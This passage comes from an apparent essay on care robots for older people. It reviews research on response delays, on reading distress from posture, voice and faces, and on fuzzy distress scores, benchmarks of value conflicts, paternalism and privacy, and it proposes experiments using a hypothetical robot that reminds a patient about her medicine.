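However, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) report the opposite in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, and argue that slower responses may be better when an algorithm helps with important decisions such as parole. Tan and colleagues also found a benefit from some delay in their own experiment, in which 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. People who waited longer rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did, and many took the delay as a sign of deliberation. But some who had long waits became frustrated or doubted that the system was reliable.

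People may see a delay as care or as incompetence depending on how hard they think the task is for a machine. Comforting Patty seems hard, so she might forgive a pause. But a designer who added an artificial delay to make SAM seem thoughtful would be deceiving her and using up time that SAM might need.

*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a large field study, used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. When a visitor asked a question that a model had answered before, the site randomly showed either a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or a stored one, which appeared almost at once. Across 265 texts shown both ways, the same text won 57 per cent of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared almost at once. Visitors also called the instant version less complete and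 more often incorrect.

Once an answer was appearing gradually, extra waiting did not increase its votes. But visitors who waited longer for the first answers were less likely to ask a second question. Each doubling of the wait reduced that chance by 1.3 percentage points, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. If Patty reacts the same way, a slow SAM may lose the chance to find out that the tablets are the wrong ones. SAM should therefore start answering soon and deliver the answer gradually, as happens with speech anyway.

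If identical words can lose half their votes because of how they appear, as happened in the French voting, people's ratings of a robot's decisions will partly depend on its timing. To find out whether more thinking improves those decisions, researchers need judges who can't tell how long the robot thought.

### What would settle it for robots

None of these experiments gave a robot different amounts of time to think about the same ethical conflict while a person waited. The games have scores but no moral conflicts. In the contractualist experiment, the prompts that made models write more also improved their answers to hard cases, but those prompts changed what the models thought about as well as how much. A direct test would have to measure p(t) and h(t) separately, then check whether their product predicts the outcomes when a robot decides in real time.

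To measure p(t), researchers could record the sensor readings from a few hundred conflicts, including refusals, falls and interruptions. They would freeze each scene and give the same robot a randomly chosen thinking time, such as 0.2, 1, 5 or 20 seconds. Nurses, patients and relatives would judge its choices without knowing how long it had thought. Some conflicts have several acceptable answers, so the judges should be able to accept more than one. The results should also show where the judges disagreed.

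To measure h(t), the researchers would give the robot an acceptable action in advance and delay that action by a random amount of time. This would show how often help still works after 1 second or 20 seconds, regardless of how well the robot chooses. Actors could play patients who refuse their medicine, and padded dummies could stand in for people who fall.

In the last part, the robot would choose for itself while the scene kept moving. If it did worse than p(t) × h(t) predicted, the formula would have left something out. For instance, the robot with two proxy humans calculated quickly but kept changing its decision. The analysis should include every trial, especially those in which the robot ran out of time and took the default action. Otherwise, it would repeat the mistake in the research on cooperation.

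The number of trials needed depends on the smallest difference in accuracy that matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 0.80 from one of 0.90, researchers would need about 200 independent conflicts for each thinking time. To distinguish 0.90 from 0.92, they would need about 3,200. That many trials is practical with recorded scenes but not with actors and a physical robot. Using the same conflicts for every thinking time would reduce the number needed.

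If accuracy hardly improved after the first half second, checking rules or matching learned cases would be enough for most conflicts, and designers could focus on improving the rules and cases. If accuracy kept rising for 20 seconds, simulation or a slow planner would be worth having wherever h(t) stayed high. Average accuracy could also combine cases of both kinds. It might rise from 0.80 to 0.90 because the robot becomes slightly more likely to get every case right, or because one case in ten goes from certainly wrong to certainly right. In the second situation, the best policy would be to adjust the amount of thought to each case, provided the robot could quickly recognise the one in ten that benefits.

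## Whether a robot can tell what a person needs by watching

If a robot misreads a situation, more thinking seldom corrects its decision. SAM could run its three-question tree in milliseconds, but one of the questions is whether Patty is upset. A written rule, a stored case or a simulation depends on the answer just as much. People who want SAM to act on its own quick judgement have to assume that it can read her well enough, which those who would leave the choice to a nurse have more reason to doubt.

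In the scenario Wilson describes, Patty is distressed because the story says so. A real SAM would have only a shaking voice, a hand pushing a cup away and its records of earlier days. It would need to work out several different things from these, shown here with some invented details:

| | Patty at 8:05 | Can a camera show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What she does | Pushes the cup away and says no | Yes |
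| What she feels | Fear | Partly |
| What she wants | To speak to her sister before she takes anything | Hardly, unless she says so |
| What she needs | Her usual medicine, which is not what the pharmacy sent | Only if SAM also knows the prescription |
| What she has agreed to | Reminders and calls to the nurse, but not calls to her son | No |

Patty could want the pill or not want it, whether she is frightened or calm. She could also need a medicine she doesn't want, or refuse today what she agreed to last month. Wilson also mentions a person with depression who doesn't want to do a task that the robot must see completed. Even a perfect reading of this person's mood would not determine whether the mood or the task should take priority.

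### What a camera can show

Watching works best for visible events. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, built a system that monitors a scene and decides when to step in, without waiting for a request. A small, fast model checks the scene five times a second and selects either silence or a response. When it selects a response, a larger model works out what to say or do. The researchers trained the fast model on 224,268 sequences from ordinary videos, including many in which the right decision was to stay silent.

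The system was tested on a Reachy Mini robot in 60 cases, such as guiding someone through an activity or warning of a hazard. On average, its timing was off by 1.3 seconds for guidance and warnings and by 2.0 seconds when someone needed attention. Four general AI models were off by 1.6 to 21 seconds. The system also completed more of the required help than any of them. In separate recordings, the robot approached a person who sat down holding their leg, and another person went back for a forgotten phone.

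These results are impressive for events that a bystander could see. The system did less well when it had to decide for itself what mattered. On a set of videos, it scored 42 out of 100 when the researchers told it what kind of help to give, and 33 when they gave it only a general role. A system scores high only if it responds at most of the right moments and at few others. When given only a general role, the system also responded 0.18 times a minute, or about 11 times an hour, when the annotators had marked no need. The highest-scoring rival made over 40 times as many such responses. The rate might be lower in a quiet bedroom, but Patty would not tolerate 11 needless interruptions an hour for long.

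An older design shows how much a robot can learn from posture alone. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) built Dori, a teddy-bear robot with a camera and a medicine dispenser. They interviewed 47 professional caregivers (25 medical staff and 22 nursing care workers). One case they discussed was Mr A, who has nearly fallen twice. He lets the robot monitor him in the bathroom, but not while he undresses.

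Kim and colleagues had Dori extract the positions of the person's joints from each camera image, without having to store the image. Dori uses 17 points on the body and checks whether any of them has moved noticeably from its average position over the previous four frames. If so, it fits a jointed model of a person to the points to identify the movement. When someone sat down, the hip and knee angles reached about 70 degrees, and they returned to zero when the person stood up. In a sudden fall, the hip angle went to about −70 degrees. The researchers demonstrated this on sample movements and left trials in older people's homes for later.

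Joint positions protect Mr A's privacy better than a video would, but they leave out most of what SAM would need. A skeleton of 17 points can show someone pushing a cup away, but not that Patty is crying or that the tablets in the cup are the wrong colour.

### Degrees of distress

The SLEEC rule about curtains requires a robot to assess more than posture, because the robot may override an undressed user's privacy only if she is highly distressed. A designer could define "highly distressed" as a pulse above some number, but then a difference of one beat per minute could determine whether the robot classified someone as distressed or calm.

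In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a description can be partly true. A membership of 0 means that the description doesn't fit at all, and 1 means that it fits completely. Membership is not a probability. The robot may know a person's pulse exactly and still rate it "high" to degree 0.4, because the word "high" is vague.

The robot takes the user's age, pulse, blood pressure and temperature and calculates how well each reading fits the labels low, medium and high. Rules then combine the labels. For example, an old person whose three readings are all high is highly distressed. Each rule counts only as much as its worst-fitting condition, which gives it a weight wᵢ. Low, medium and high distress have typical values Dᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot takes the weighted average:

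D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi treat a pulse from 90 to 153 as medium, one above 180 as high, and anything between as partly both. Suppose the user's pulse is 165 and membership changes in a straight line. Her pulse is then high to degree (165 − 153)/27 ≈ 0.44 and medium to degree 0.56. To keep the example short, ignore her age and assume that her other readings completely fit two rules, one linking a medium pulse to medium distress and the other linking a high pulse to high distress. Then

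D* = (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.44) / (0.56 + 0.44) ≈ 0.63

The value in Assadi and Inverardi's own example is 0.635, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains in both cases.

The sharp cut-off has therefore moved to the end of the calculation. In this example, D* reaches 0.6 at a pulse of 162, so the curtains stay closed at 161 and open at 163. The pulse at which they open now depends on the user's other readings, so no single measurement has to define distress. The final decision still treats privacy as one of two states. The robot classes the user as dressed or undressed from scores she has given her own clothes, and if she is undressed, only her distress affects the decision. A designer could make fuller use of the method by having the robot respond differently at different levels of D*, such as asking a question at 0.4 and calling someone at 0.8, or by having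 it open the curtains halfway.

The pulse bands are a bigger problem than the threshold. A range of 90 to 153 beats per minute is the usual target for exercise at age 40, which is 50 to 85 per cent of a maximum of 180. A terrified woman lying in bed with a pulse of 110 would count as medium, while someone who had just sprinted upstairs might count as partly high. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate their method with a worked case but do not test it on people.

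### How much faces and voices reveal

Better bands would not help much if outward signs reveal little about how distressed a person feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested this with speech. Most emotion software learns from labels that onlookers give to recordings. The researchers trained models on such labels, then compared the models' estimates with the speakers' own reports after 273 monologues. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

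A model that analyzed speakers' voices scored 0.48 at predicting how worked up onlookers thought the speakers were, but 0.03 at predicting how worked up the speakers said they felt. Predictions of whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant scored higher, at about 0.3 for most models. Those scores reached 0.6 to 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something personally important, although a language model classified which topics were important.

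Patty's medicine matters to her, so SAM might be able to tell from her words that she is unhappy. But whether she is "highly distressed" also depends on how worked up she is, which the models could barely predict. The emotion zones of the robot that fetches household objects also depend on how worked up the person is. Agreement was considerably better on a second set of recordings, but those were acted, and the speakers rated their feelings afterwards while watching themselves.

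The evidence on faces is mixed too. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a review of research on facial expressions, says that people smile more often when they are happy, but calls the general link between feelings and faces "weak and variable". Another review, *From seeing to showing*, notes that for social reasons people sometimes show a face that contradicts their feelings. For example, Patty may smile at a nurse because she doesn't want to worry him or her.

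The best evidence that faces do carry a good deal of information about emotion comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 of the 21 dimensions of emotion that participants reported. However, the study also found massive individual differences, and a pattern that holds across tens of thousands of reactions can still be a poor guide to one person at a given moment.

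A robot that lives with Patty could learn her particular signs, which is probably the best way to handle individual differences. A general correction for age would be much less useful, because *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* lists some studies in which older people's expressions were weaker than younger people's, some in which they were stronger, and some in which they were no different.

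High scores for emotion-reading software don't necessarily mean it can tell what a person feels. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models can exceed the level of agreement among experts on fine-grained facial emotion. This is progress in labelling faces, but experts can agree on a label and all be wrong about the feeling. Tests also often use posed faces. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* warns that posed expressions may make software look better than it is, partly because patients in real clinics mask pain or anxiety.

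A nurse can't read feelings perfectly either. In El-Tawil and colleagues' monologues, human onlookers' ratings of how worked up the speakers were did not agree at all with the speakers' own reports. It would be unfair to expect SAM to be more accurate than people, but a nurse who isn't sure how Patty feels can ask her.

### Why a short question can beat longer watching

Winfield's robot did something similar when it called out "danger!" to a proxy human. If the proxy replied "ok, understood", the robot changed its label for the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and did not intervene. Tracking the proxy for longer could not have shown whether it knew about the danger, because people may walk towards a hazard along the same path whether or not they know about it.

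Patty's refusal has the same structure. Suppose SAM thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she has noticed the wrong tablets and a 95 per cent chance that she is only frightened. If she is equally likely to push the cup away in either case, the chances stay at 5 and 95 per cent no matter how many times SAM sees her do it.

Now SAM asks, "Is something wrong with the tablets?" Suppose she would say yes 70 per cent of the time if they were wrong, and 5 per cent of the time if she were only frightened. If she says yes, the chance that they are wrong becomes

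(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.42

One answer has raised the chance from 5 to 42 per cent, which is easily enough to justify calling the nurse. Asking also lets Patty tell SAM what she wants and agree to something or refuse it, which she couldn't do if SAM only watched her, however accurately.

Asking a person what they need is harder than the experiment suggests. Winfield's proxy human was a robot, so its "ok, understood" could be taken at face value. A person might say the same words to end the conversation, or without having understood. SAM could ask Patty to explain in her own words what the pill is for, but this takes longer and may feel like an exam. If she is unconscious, she can't answer at all, so a robot still has to recognise a fall by watching.

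Constant questions would also be a burden. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learned their habits by observation to robots that needed continual instruction. They also cite research on domestic work that describes the ideal helper as someone who notices what needs doing. These are good reasons to let a robot lay the table unprompted, but the case is weaker for medicine, where a wrong guess does much more harm than a question.

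### Acting on the answer

Asking Patty what she cares about helps only if SAM then acts on her reply. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested whether AI models used in robotics can do this. Their benchmark contains 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, a description and several possible actions (59,612 in total). In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears. The robot could clean the slippery floor or comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

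Han and colleagues first let ten vision-language models choose freely. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first. A model picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when that value matched its default choice, but a wrong action about 80 per cent of the time when the two conflicted.

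Choosing at random would have produced about as many errors. The instruction must still have had some effect, because a model that kept to its default would have been wrong almost every time. But a user could not rely on such a robot to put her privacy ahead of tidiness or caution when she asked it to. A robot with this fault could make little use of the ethical profiles in which shopping-centre users rank their priorities.

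Han and colleagues find two causes. Models often fail to recognise which value an action serves, for instance that waiting outside a door protects privacy. They also tend to choose the default. Even when a model correctly identified the value behind an action, it chose correctly in only 16 to 29 per cent of the conflicting cases. Further training on other scenes from the benchmark raised one small model's accuracy in these cases from 18 to 78 per cent.

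The synthetic scenes limit these results. Language models wrote the situations, invented the reactions of the people in them and derived the value labels from those reactions, so the trained model may have partly learned how other models label values. Two of the researchers checked samples of the automatic filtering, and one spent about 30 hours checking the images, which an image model drew, for errors. But nobody asked real residents what they would have wanted. The ten models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 might follow such instructions much better. And each scene is a single moment with a fixed list of actions, so a model can't ask a question and use the reply unless asking is on the list.

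### The price of a wrong guess

SAM may nag Patty when she is frightened if it misses her distress, and it may stop taking her seriously if it detects distress that isn't there. The second mistake easily leads to paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good, because a robot that treats every refusal as a symptom of distress won't treat any refusal as a choice it has to respect.

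Kim and colleagues asked their 47 interviewees about Mr K, who ignores the robot's instructions to take his lunchtime medicine because it makes him very sleepy. Both groups tended to think the robot should not give up at once, and many wanted it to offer the medicine at least three times. Dori therefore stops after three prompts and sends a record to Mr K's family and medical staff. Three prompts are milder than force, and they give a forgetful person a fair chance to change his mind. But Mr K has a good reason for refusing, and repeating an instruction won't reveal it. A robot that asked why could tell his doctor about the sleepiness, who might then change the dose or the time.

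None of the 47 people spoke as a user of the robot. Kim and colleagues also assumed that older adults have the same goals as their families, so their study leaves out the disagreement that makes Mr K's case hard.

Defenders of paternalism can reply, rightly for some patients, that a refusal may come from confusion and that respecting it could amount to neglect. But *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications on robots in the care of older people, still lists two questions as unsettled. The first is who should make decisions, and how, when a person is cognitively impaired. The second is when a robot may act without consent to protect someone. A robot can't answer either question by guessing from a person's face or pulse.

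A reasonable compromise is to let a guess justify only actions that the person can easily decline. If SAM thinks that Patty is frightened, it can sit with her, ask a question or offer to ring her sister. If the guess is wrong, she can say no and lose only a few seconds. To override her, SAM would need firmer grounds, such as an arrangement she had agreed to earlier or a nurse's decision. A collapse would be an exception, because waiting for an answer could kill her. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that "permission to act remains distinct from an inferred need".

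SAM has to watch Patty to guess what she needs, so she loses some privacy even when it guesses correctly. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a home robot that decides what help to offer based on the user's actions over the past five minutes, activities over the past seven days and last five requests. A week of activities can reveal when she sleeps, who visits and how often she uses the bathroom. Leineweber and colleagues note that monitoring that feels intrusive to one person can feel like freedom to someone who would otherwise have to leave home.

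A robot can reduce the intrusion by processing images internally and deleting them, as Dori can. This does more to address worries about leaks than worries about being watched. Mr A may still want the robot out of the bathroom even if it reduces him to 17 points. Interviewees disagreed about whether the robot should stop filming as soon as the older person told it to. Medical staff leaned towards yes (5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7), while care workers leaned slightly towards no (3.8). Kim and colleagues had Dori explain why it is watching, ask once more and then switch off the camera, though it may ask up to three times during certain care tasks. Building the off switch into the robot's fixed program would be safer than relying on a model to follow the request, since the models in Han and colleagues' tests neglected privacy.

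### How to find out

Tests on recorded data can make a robot that watches people look better than it is. Patel and Chernova point out that researchers usually test such robots on records of people who never react to the robot. In a real home, someone has to put back a cup the robot fetched by mistake, and the owner may change her routine to avoid the robot. They propose measuring the robot's value as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of what gets done and ΔC is the change in effort, both compared with what would have happened without the robot. When they tested earlier methods with a simulated user who adapted to the robot, the methods performed much worse, and some robots created more work than they saved. Their own method still performed well, but a language model simulated the user, so the result still needs to be checked with people.

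A single score would not be enough for an assistive robot, because each row of the table about Patty needs its own standard. Video can confirm what she did. Only she can report what she felt and wanted, preferably within minutes. A clinician who knows her prescriptions can judge what she needed, and a written record can show what she had agreed to. A robot might do very well at recognizing what she did and badly at the rest.

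Researchers could then compare three versions of SAM in real homes over several weeks. One would act on what it observed, one would ask at set times without watching, and one would use observation only to decide when to ask. The researchers should count needless interruptions and ignored refusals as well as successes, and include people who find it hard to speak, since questions work least well for them. Serious distress may be rare, but if each participant had one episode a week, 50 participants would provide about 400 episodes in eight weeks. If the version that never watched worked as well as the others, Patty could get her reminders without a camera in her bedroom.
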